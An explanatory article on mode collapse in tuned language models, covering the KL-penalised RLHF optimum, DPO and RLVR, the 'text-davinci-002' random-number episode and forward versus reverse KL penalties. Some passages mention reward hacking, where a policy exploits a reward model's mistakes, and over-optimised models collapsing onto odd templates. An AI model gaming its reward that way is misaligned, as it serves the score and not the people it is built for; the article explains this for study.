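# Mode collapse in fine-tuned language models and their imitation of the reference model's most likely responses

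## Background: reference models, greedy outputs and how the question arose

Mode collapse is the concentration of a language model's probability on one or a few responses to a prompt when many responses would be acceptable. A collapsed model keeps giving the same few answers when asked repeatedly for a random number or the opening of a story. Users notice this mostly in models that developers have tuned to follow instructions and please human raters. One proposed explanation is that tuning mostly amplifies existing preferences among acceptable responses and adds few new ones, so the tuned model settles on the responses to which an earlier copy of the model assigned the highest probability.

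The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generative model that tends to become more repetitive as it trains. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024), an early academic report, applied the term to language models. In a sample of 4,374 stories, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo wrote more generic and repetitive stories than the company's earlier tuned models, and changed them little when the prompt asked for a different author. More recent work uses the term in a narrower sense tied to rewards. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) applies it to a model that focuses on a small set of high-reward responses and suppresses others that are equally valid. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* points out that, besides writing dull prose, a collapsed model is worse at simulating a varied population, and that sampling many attempts at a hard problem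 helps less when the attempts are all alike.

### Probability, greedy outputs and modes

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever it has written so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,\pi(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)\cdots$$

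A base model is a model that has been pretrained on a large body of text but not yet tuned. Models usually generate a response by drawing each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities. Temperature 1 leaves them unchanged, lower values favour the likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next token, which produces the greedy output.

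The greedy output is not always the mode, which is the most likely complete response. Suppose a prompt asks for a Californian city and every answer is two tokens long. The model gives "San" a probability of 0.6 and "Los" 0.4. The next token after "San" is "Francisco" (0.40), "Diego" (0.35) or "Jose" (0.25), and the next token after "Los" is "Angeles" (0.95) or "Altos" (0.05). Greedy decoding takes "San" and then "Francisco", a response with probability 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24. But the mode is Los Angeles, with probability 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. Greedy decoding misses it because "San", the more likely first token, splits its probability among three cities.

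This matters for any claim that tuning "sharpens" a model. Sharpening means raising a distribution to a power above 1 and rescaling it to sum to 1, which makes likely items more likely and unlikely ones less so. Squaring the probabilities of the five whole responses and rescaling raises Los Angeles to 0.54 and lowers San Francisco to 0.21. Doing the same at each token instead puts San Francisco slightly ahead, at 0.32 to 0.31 for Los Angeles.

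A model's single most likely response, its mode, can be empty even if the model almost always gives an answer. A good answer of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003. If the model also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of saying nothing, the empty response is far more likely than that answer. Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, searched for the exact modes of LLaMA-7B, a base model, and of two tuned descendants, Alpaca and Guanaco, on 1,000 prompts. Some of the modes were empty. For the two tuned models, this happened mostly on prompts where the model's probability was widely spread. One of LLaMA's non-empty modes repeated the prompt word for word. Because the most likely response is often not what anyone would want, anyone who claims that tuned models imitate it has to specify whether they mean the mode, the greedy output,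 or the most likely of the sensible answers.

Two quantities measure spread and change. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A model that always gives the same response has an entropy of zero, and one that picks evenly among the 101 integers from 0 to 100 has 6.7 bits. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

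$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. Because $\pi$ weights the sum, the divergence grows large when the new model often gives responses that were improbable under the old one. Dropping a response that was probable under the old model increases the divergence comparatively little.

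### How tuning changes the probabilities

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect example responses and train the model to make them more likely. In principle, the model learns the variety of the examples as well as their content. If seven in ten examples open the same way, it learns to open that way about seven times in ten. But the examples tend to be more uniform than internet text. Springer, Advani and colleagues found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that, because of this uniformity, SFT often narrows the range of meanings a model produces, and that the trade-off between following instructions and keeping variety gets worse in larger models.

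Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically comes next. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out the usual steps. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$, and developers use their choices to train a reward model $r$, which gives each response a score. The training assumes that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model in training, called the policy, then generates responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Because the policy learns from its own output at this stage, a response it never produces can't be rewarded.

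Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It relies on the known formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective to turn the comparisons straight into a training loss:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's rises, relative to the same ratio under a fixed earlier model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

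Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) still samples responses and rewards them, but it replaces the learned score with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way to train reasoning models.

### The reference model

The fixed earlier model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the reference model. In RLHF it enters through a penalty. The policy is trained to maximise

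$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where the first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, developers usually apply the reward once, at the end of a response, and spread the penalty over its tokens. Each token costs about $\beta$ times the difference between its log-probability under the policy and under the reference.

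The penalty is used because reward models make mistakes. A policy trained only to maximise the score will find responses that exploit those mistakes, and training can collapse onto a narrow set of such responses. The reference model is already fluent, tends to follow instructions and favours reasonable responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty as discouraging the policy from raising the probability of anything that was unlikely under the reference model. Exploitation is less of a risk in RLVR, since a correctness check is harder to fool than a learned reward model. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of his 2026 course on post-training that developers regularise RLVR too, but with different best practices.

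The reference model is almost always the SFT model. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes this and criticizes the field for hardly asking whether it should be. DPO typically uses the SFT model too, but some RLHF pipelines use the base model instead.

This detail makes the evidence much harder to interpret, because many experiments compare a tuned model with its base model, which is two training stages earlier. Say that a base model opens its stories in a certain way 30% of the time, the SFT model 70%, and the final RLHF model 70%. The final model seems to strongly exaggerate the base model's tendency, but RLHF did not change the rate from that of its reference, the SFT model. The opposite error is also possible. If the base model gave a low probability to the final model's most likely answer, that answer may still have been the SFT model's most likely one.

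### Three outcomes that look alike

Suppose a prompt has three acceptable answers, A, B and C, which human raters like equally, and one wrong answer, D. The reference model gives A the highest probability. In each case below, tuning removes D, but its effect on the other three answers varies from case to case.

| | A | B | C | D (wrong) | Entropy (bits) | KL from reference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
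| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1.91 | 0 |
| Odds kept | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.49 | 0.32 |
| Odds exaggerated | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Collapse onto an answer the reference did not favour | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.22 | 2.39 |

Where the odds are kept, A is five-thirds as likely as B, as in the reference. The tuned model has less entropy and gives A more often, but only because it no longer gives the wrong answer. In the exaggerated case, calculated by cubing the reference's probabilities for A, B and C, A is more than four times as likely as B, although no rater preferred A. In the last row, the model has settled on C, the least likely of the acceptable answers, which imitation of the reference cannot explain.

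Entropy falls in all three cases, so a drop in entropy does not distinguish them. The greedy output alone is not enough either, because it is A both when tuning keeps the odds and when it exaggerates them. Distinguishing the cases requires comparing the odds among acceptable answers before and after tuning, with the right model as the "before".

The model in the bottom row diverges from the reference by 2.39 bits, as the last column shows. A model that put 0.97 on A, 0.02 on B and 0.01 on C would be just as repetitive, but would diverge by only 1.13 bits. If something in training pushes a policy to collapse, the KL penalty is therefore smaller when it collapses onto the reference's most likely response, which is some reason to expect collapsed models to repeat that response. The penalty doesn't explain why a policy would collapse in the first place, since it is smallest when the policy does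 not move at all.

A model can collapse away from the reference when the reward overwhelms the penalty. Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, recalled a model that OpenAI had accidentally trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, its stories ended up at a wedding party. OpenAI also published samples from a summarising model that it had pushed too far against a learned reward. The summaries followed one template from post to post, complete with misspellings such as "postponees". It is hard to believe that either pattern was the original model's most likely output.

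### The "97" episode

Both of those stories reached a wide audience through *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture published in November 2022 under the name janus. The post compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model tuned to follow instructions, with davinci, an earlier base model. Asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same evasive answer each time, to the effect that there is no one answer, with many tokens above 99% probability. (A reader who re-ran the bare question found that the evasive opening had a probability of only about 36%, and that roughly half of the answers simply affirmed that bugs are real. The model was still far less varied than davinci.)

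The random-number test became the best-known example. When prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The tuned model put much more probability on 97 than on any other number. Under other wordings, its most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10% and 70%. When the prompt said the number came from a fair die, the highest face was the most likely answer. The tuned model's probabilities spread out only when janus had it imitate a Python interpreter, and they were then more even than davinci's.

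In the comments, Christiano suggested that a large part of fine-tuning consists of the model learning to stick with its temperature-0 answer wherever it can, because that answer is the most likely to be correct or reasonable. On unfamiliar prompts, the effect would then be much the same as scaling up all the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities. He added that tuning must do something slightly more sophisticated, since tuned models avoid some of the faults of greedy text. This hypothesis is about sharpening at the level of tokens, so it concerns greedy outputs and has no direct bearing on modes.

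Another commenter restated the idea as a tendency to push probability onto the base model's most likely tokens, and proposed that this explained text-davinci-002's preference for 97. Christiano had not used the idea for that, and it fits badly, because scaling up every logit by the same factor cannot change which token is most likely, and davinci's most likely number was 42. The post noted that text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers appeared uncorrelated with davinci's. Janus suspected that the true base model was code-davinci-002, but its ranking also looked unrelated to text-davinci-002's. 97 therefore belongs in the bottom row of the table when judged against the base model.

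Janus also tested whether a higher temperature would undo the collapse. If tuning had only multiplied all the logits by some factor, a temperature equal to that factor would restore the base model's variety, and a lower one would still give coherent text. At a temperature of 1.4, the answers about bugs changed little. At 1.9, the text eventually became nonsense, but the text before that stayed close to the usual answer. This is evidence against uniform scaling, at least on this prompt.

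Christiano had a separate explanation for the random numbers. The reward model scores each response without information about the policy's other likely responses, so it cannot reward a good spread of answers. He expected a policy could still learn to randomise sensibly in the limit, but it might need orders of magnitude more labels.

That explanation wrongly assumes that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF. On 19 November janus posted a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after hearing from several credible sources that it was not. OpenAI then disclosed that it had trained the model with a method it called FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF.

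This made a direct comparison possible, and Arthur Conmy of Conjecture published one in March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. On the original prompt, text-davinci-002 collapsed onto 97 but text-davinci-003 did not. Across four random-number prompts, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. Conmy suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF might preserve variety, since a small divergence from the reference model limits how far entropy can fall, and ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. The argument is sound, but he assumed that the reference was the base model. If OpenAI used the SFT model instead, as is usual, the penalty protected only the variety that remained after SFT. Conmy also warned that the bound on entropy might be too loose to matter in practice.

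Four prompts that all ask for a number are a narrow test, and Conmy acknowledged contrary evidence, including OpenAI's report that RLHF had made GPT-4's probabilities less well calibrated. The writer Gwern Branwen objected to the measure itself. In his experience, text-davinci-003 was much more repetitive than the other model, and almost all its poems were bland. The entropy of the next token can miss this, because a model may have many ways of wording each sentence while its stories all end the same way, such as at a wedding. Conmy replied that he had tried to compare whole completions by the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), but had given up when the method placed similar completions far apart.

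The episode showed that a model can collapse without any reinforcement learning of its own, which agrees with what Springer and colleagues later found for SFT. It did not explain why text-davinci-002 answered 97 so often. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that the highly rated samples for FeedME came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. Some of those models may have been through RLHF, in which case text-davinci-002 could have copied that answer from them. OpenAI released neither the samples nor a list of the models that produced them, so nobody outside the company could check.

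## What the training objective asks for

Mode collapse is partly a question of algebra for models trained with RLHF, which do not include text-davinci-002. For a given reward, reference model and value of β, exactly one distribution over responses maximises the objective, and it has a short formula. If that distribution is concentrated on a few responses, better optimisation will only bring a model closer to collapse. If it is varied and trained models still collapse, the cause must be the training process.

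### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt, so that $x$ can drop out of the notation, and suppose that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. The task is to choose probabilities $\pi(y)$, summing to 1, that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The usual derivation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) goes through step by step, adds a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to enforce the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

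$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Rearranging gives $\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta + c$, where the constant $c$ is the same for every response. Exponentiating and rescaling then gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y')}{\beta}\right).$$

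The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that depends only on the response's reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the best policy as the posterior.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a shorter proof, which rewrites the objective as

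$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on the policy, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. Any other policy scores below the maximum by β times its divergence from $\pi^*$. When β is small, a policy can be quite far from $\pi^*$ and score only slightly below the maximum.

### The odds between two responses

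$Z$ is the same for every response, so it cancels in a ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) built their diagnosis on this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. When two responses earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1, so their relative odds are the same under the best policy as under the reference model. Because β drops out, weakening the penalty does not change those odds.

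When two responses have different rewards, the ratio of the better one's probability to the other's grows exponentially with the reward gap divided by β. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards 0.1 apart. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the higher-reward response becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

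Equal rewards are normal in RLVR, where every correct answer usually scores 1 and every wrong one 0. In RLHF, a learned reward model produces a continuous score, so exact ties are rare and equally good responses usually get slightly different scores.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three correct answers, A, B and C, and a wrong answer, D. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.38. The reward is 1 for each correct answer and 0 for D.

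At β = 0.1, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is $e^{10}$, about 22,026, for a correct answer and 1 for the wrong one. Multiplying each reference probability by its factor gives 11,013 for A, 2,203 for B, 441 for C and 0.38 for D. Dividing each of these by their sum, 13,657, gives the probabilities in the third row of the table.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
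| Correct answers earn 1, β = 1 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Correct answers earn 1, β = 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.00003 |
| Correct answers earn 1, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| B earns 1.1, β = 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00002 |
| B earns 1.1, β = 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 0.00001 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ |

As long as the correct answers earn the same reward, tuning keeps A, B and C in the reference model's ratio of 25 to 5 to 1. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes D even less likely but barely changes C's probability, which can never exceed 0.02/0.62, or 3.2%. Entropy falls from 1.48 bits to 0.83 even though the odds among the correct answers stay the same.

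Raising B's reward to 1.1 multiplies B's odds against A by $\exp(0.1/\beta)$. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is 2.7, too small to overcome A's five-to-one lead. At β = 0.01 it is about 22,000, and B gets nearly all the probability. The two answers are equally likely at β = 0.1/ln 5, or about 0.062. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a similar prediction in a small simulation with two high-reward peaks, where the peak that was more likely under the reference had the lower reward. The formula predicted that the trained policy's more likely peak would change at β ≈ 0.132, and it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

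Because B has the higher reward, the model in the last row collapses onto B, which the reference gave only one time in ten. If A had earned the extra 0.1 instead, its probability would have exceeded 0.9999 at the same β, and this would have looked like extreme imitation of the reference. This objective therefore exaggerates the reference's preferences among acceptable answers only if the reward also favours the answers that are likely under the reference. Typicality bias in human ratings would be one source of such a reward.

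### How little a full collapse costs

The identity for the shortfall shows that, at these odds, the objective penalizes a policy only slightly for always giving the same correct answer. If every correct answer earns a reward of 1, a policy that always answers A has a divergence of ln(1/0.81), about 0.2, from the best policy. This lowers its score by about 0.02 at β = 0.1 and by about 0.0002 at β = 0.001. Even a policy that always answers C, the least likely correct answer, loses only about 0.003 at β = 0.001.

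This helps explain an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues that does not quite fit their theory. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to generate a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, and anything else earned 0. Most runs reached a reward close to 1. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one run ended up giving a single answer. In most of them the answer was 1, which was already more likely under the untuned model.

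The best policy would have kept the reference model's odds between 1 and 2. The theory therefore fits the direction of most of these collapses, but it doesn't predict that the other number would disappear. If the reference had split evenly, dropping one number would lower the objective by β ln 2, which is 0.0007 at β = 0.001 and 0.02 at β = 0.03. These differences are so small that noise in gradient training could plausibly determine the outcome.

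### Long responses

The example used single answers with probabilities such as 0.50 and 0.02. The gaps between whole responses of a few hundred tokens are far larger and are easiest to measure in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A gap of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The gap between A and C is a factor of 25, which is ln 25, or 3.2 nats.

If the reference model gives the tokens in one 200-token response an average probability (a geometric mean) of 0.60, and those in another of the same length 0.50, the difference in fluency is not dramatic. But the gap is ln(0.60/0.50) = 0.18 nats per token, or 36 nats over 200 tokens. For the less likely response to become the more likely one, its reward must be higher by more than 36β, which is 3.6 at β = 0.1, 0.36 at β = 0.01 and 0.036 at β = 0.001.

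If rewards are either 0 or 1, a correct response can gain at most 1/β nats on a wrong one, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1. A correct response that starts 36 nats behind a wrong one is therefore still 26 nats behind under the best policy. A strong penalty can thus preserve the reference model's mistakes as well as its variety.

These figures are for particular strings of text, though, and what users notice is usually a kind of response, such as a story that ends at a wedding. Adding up the formula over all responses of a kind $S$ gives

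$$\pi^*(S) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(S)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\exp(r/\beta)\mid S\right].$$

If all acceptable stories earn the same reward, the odds of a wedding over other endings stay the same as in the reference model, and they may be modest. Suppose half of the reference model's stories end at a wedding and 2% end at a funeral. The log-probability gap between the two kinds of ending is 3.2 nats, even if two individual stories differ by 40 nats. At β = 0.1, an extra reward of about 0.32 for every funeral story would make the two endings equally common.

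### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a concern about fairness. When raters disagree on a matter of opinion, a tuned model should arguably reproduce their split. RLHF assumes a logistic model of raters, in which the difference between two responses' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 70% of raters prefer tea to coffee, tea's reward is higher by ln(7/3), about 0.85.

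At β = 1, the best policy multiplies the raters' odds by the reference model's odds. If the reference suggests tea 80% of the time, the tuned model will suggest it about 90% of the time, since the raters' odds of 7/3 times the reference's odds of 4 is about 9.3. If the reference suggests tea only 1% of the time, the tuned model will suggest it just 2.3% of the time, although most raters preferred tea. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this *preference collapse*, where the reference is so lopsided that the raters' preferences have almost no effect. They stress that it happens even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. The tuned model matches the raters only if β is 1 and the reference gives the options equal probability.

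The requirement on β matters even when the reference is indifferent. At β = 0.1, the best policy raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, so a 70–30 split becomes odds of about 4,800 to 1 and coffee almost vanishes. Preference collapse, as the paper defines it, is often the opposite case, in which a lopsided reference stays lopsided. If the raters are evenly split, the best policy keeps a 99-to-1 reference's odds without exaggerating them.

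Xiao and colleagues tested how unevenly real reference models divide probability between responses. They sampled two responses to each prompt in a dataset and calculated the first response's share of their combined probability. For both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, this share was very often close to 0 or 1. The reward model's preferences on the same pairs were spread much more evenly. Xiao and colleagues were unsure of the cause but suspected response length, since each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

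The measurement confirms that gaps between individual responses are huge, but it is weaker evidence that reference models give little probability to minority opinions. Two essays sampled from a highly varied model will often differ by tens of nats in log probability because one is longer or uses rarer words. Their shares will then be close to 0 and 1 even if both argue for the same thing. To find out whether an opinion is at risk, one would have to add up the probability of all the responses that express it.

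### Reversing the penalty

The standard penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is called the reverse KL, and it increases only slightly when the policy drops a likely response. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference's responses instead of the policy's, so it becomes very large when the policy almost stops giving one of them. Textbooks therefore call the reverse KL "mode-seeking" and the forward KL "mass-covering", and switching from the reverse to the forward KL looks like an obvious way to prevent collapse.

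GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition does not carry over. It comes from problems in which a simple distribution has to approximate a complicated one, such as fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The reverse KL then picks one peak and the forward KL stretches over both. A model flexible enough to represent both peaks will match the target in either direction. What matters for variety is the shape of the target, and the forward penalty has a different one:

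$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Equal rewards give equal denominators, so here too the correct answers keep the reference's odds. Applied to the four-response example, the formula gives the following results.

| Forward KL penalty | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
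| Correct answers earn 1, β = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| B earns 1.1, β = 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| B earns 1.1, β = 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

C is no more likely than before. The wrong answer still has about 4% of the probability at β = 0.1, whereas the reverse penalty nearly eliminated it. B overtakes A at β = 0.1, earlier than under the reverse penalty. At β = 0.01, B has 95% of the probability, which most people would still call collapse, but A appears one time in twenty instead of about one in 4,400.

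*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general version of this. If the best strategy's reward exceeds every other strategy's by at least Δ, then under a forward penalty the other strategies' total probability is at most $\beta(1-p)/\Delta$, where $p$ is the best strategy's probability under the reference. A small enough β therefore brings the best strategy's probability arbitrarily close to 1. The other strategies' total falls in proportion to β under the forward penalty, but exponentially in 1/β under the reverse penalty. In the example, B reaches 99% at a β of about 0.016 with the reverse penalty and about 0.0018 with the forward one.

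Xiao and colleagues extend the point to f-divergences, a wide family that includes both directions of KL. Changing the divergence changes how reward enters the formula, but the reference's odds are still a factor in the result. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that with a forward-KL penalty, the gradient of the objective is not the gradient of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target, so the properties of forward-KL fitting may not hold. They also cite work suggesting that some implementations of GRPO, a widely used algorithm for RLVR, may have been estimating the forward KL by accident.

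The choice of divergence still matters in practice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the forward and reverse KL when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, and found that the reverse KL worked better. The paper attributes this to the forward KL keeping entropy higher than is useful for mathematical reasoning. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) blame reliance on the reverse KL for a common problem in RLVR, in which models get better at answering correctly on the first attempt but worse at finding a correct answer in many attempts. Their alternative keeps drawing samples from the initial policy and penalises the trained model for making them less likely. On mathematics and SQL tasks, they report improvements on both measures.

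This is compatible with the algebra. Li and colleagues want to avoid losing solutions that the initial model could already find, and a milder decline is enough for that. GX-Chen and colleagues want every good solution to be likely, including those that the reference rarely produced, and no penalty for leaving the reference will achieve this when rewards are equal. In the abstract of their 2026 version, GX-Chen and colleagues claim more broadly that under common settings both directions "tend to specify" targets concentrated on a single high-reward region. GX-Chen's group and Xiao's group both conclude that the target has to change. GX-Chen's group raises the rewards of good but unlikely responses, and Xiao's group replaces the penalty.

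### Training with no penalty

When β is zero, the objective is just the average reward. If one response has the highest reward, the policy that maximizes this average gives that response every time. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse*. Xiao and colleagues illustrate it with a question on which 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. The majority's answer gets a slightly higher reward, so the best policy assigns it all the probability.

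Korbak and colleagues distinguish distribution collapse from two similar problems, reward hacking and poor exploration. Reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the reward model's mistakes, would disappear with a perfect reward, and poor exploration would disappear if training could try every response. Distribution collapse would remain even under both conditions. The researchers argue that even if one sentence really were the best, nobody would want a language model that could produce only that sentence. They also cite earlier experiments in translation, summarisation, story generation and dialogue, in which training for reward alone made text less fluent and less varied.

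If A, B and C tie, each earning 1, every way of dividing the probability among them gets the same average reward, so always answering C is as good as any other policy. With any positive β, however small, the best policy keeps the reference model's odds among the three. Without the penalty, the result depends on the path training takes.

A penalty can also fade away without anyone setting β to zero. Some methods measure divergence from a recent copy of the policy instead of a fixed reference. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, for instance, penalises departure from the checkpoint that generated the training data. Suppose each round reached its optimum under the same reward. Every round would multiply the probabilities by another $\exp(r/\beta)$, and after $n$ rounds the policy would be

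$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{n\,r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is now the model that training started from. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.01, which in the example takes B from 34% to 99.98%. The odds among equally rewarded answers would not change in any round.

### Results in the penalty's favour

Several authors hold that the KL penalty prevents collapse. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the penalty explains how RLHF maintains the fluency and diversity of the original model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues formally that if the reference model gives every action some probability, the best policy does too and therefore "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

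The premise of that proof is correct. An exponential is never zero, so $\pi^*$ gives nonzero probability to every response that the reference does. But in the worked example, with B's reward at 1.1 and β at 0.01, all four answers also have nonzero probability, and one would still have to sample about 4,200 responses on average to see anything other than B. A model can therefore give every answer nonzero probability and still lack variety, which is the sense of mode collapse that matters to users.

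Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about the penalty in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, because they varied the penalty's strength and measured the diversity of the answers. They trained a very small transformer to find routes through a graph of 100 nodes, where a pair of nodes can have many valid routes between them. For each pair, they sampled 100 attempts and counted the distinct correct routes. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, but its diversity kept falling until it gave only one route per pair. With a penalty, it retained many routes but made more mistakes. Stronger penalties increased both diversity and mistakes.

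Wang and colleagues call this effect double-edged. In their analysis, when training settles, any valid next step that still has some probability has a probability proportional to its probability under the base model, times an exponential factor for how likely the step is to lead to a valid route. The penalty therefore keeps steps that were unlikely under the base model from disappearing, but also keeps them from becoming common. They suggest that this accounts for conflicting reports about the penalty, which should help when the base model is already capable and hurt when it is weak.

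So the two camps are largely making different comparisons. The penalty preserves variety compared with training without one. As *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the pressure to collapse comes from maximising average reward, and the penalty only opposes it, which is why β needs careful tuning. But the penalised optimum can be extremely concentrated compared with a policy that gives all good answers a fair share, either because β is small and rewards differ slightly or because the reference was already concentrated.

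The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning preserves the breadth of a model's prior knowledge better than supervised fine-tuning does. In its example, one peak represents old knowledge and another represents a new task, and the old peak survives. This claim is about forgetting across tasks, and a model could forget nothing while still giving the same answer each time it is asked a given question. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case in which the penalised objective recovers a two-peaked target exactly, but it uses a reward designed for the purpose. That reward is positive for responses the reference model underweights and negative for those it overweights, information that an ordinary correctness check does not supply.

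All of these results assume that training reaches the optimum or at least settles, but developers often stop earlier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance from where it started. When training stops early, the policy may not be close to $\pi^*$, and the variety of its responses depends on which ones gained probability first.

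## What gradient training adds

The best policy keeps the reference model's odds among equally good responses, but each gradient step in training shifts those odds toward the likelier ones. If training stops early, or the penalty is too weak to correct the imbalance later, the trained model gives the likelier responses even higher odds than the reference model did, although neither the raters nor the objective rewarded this.

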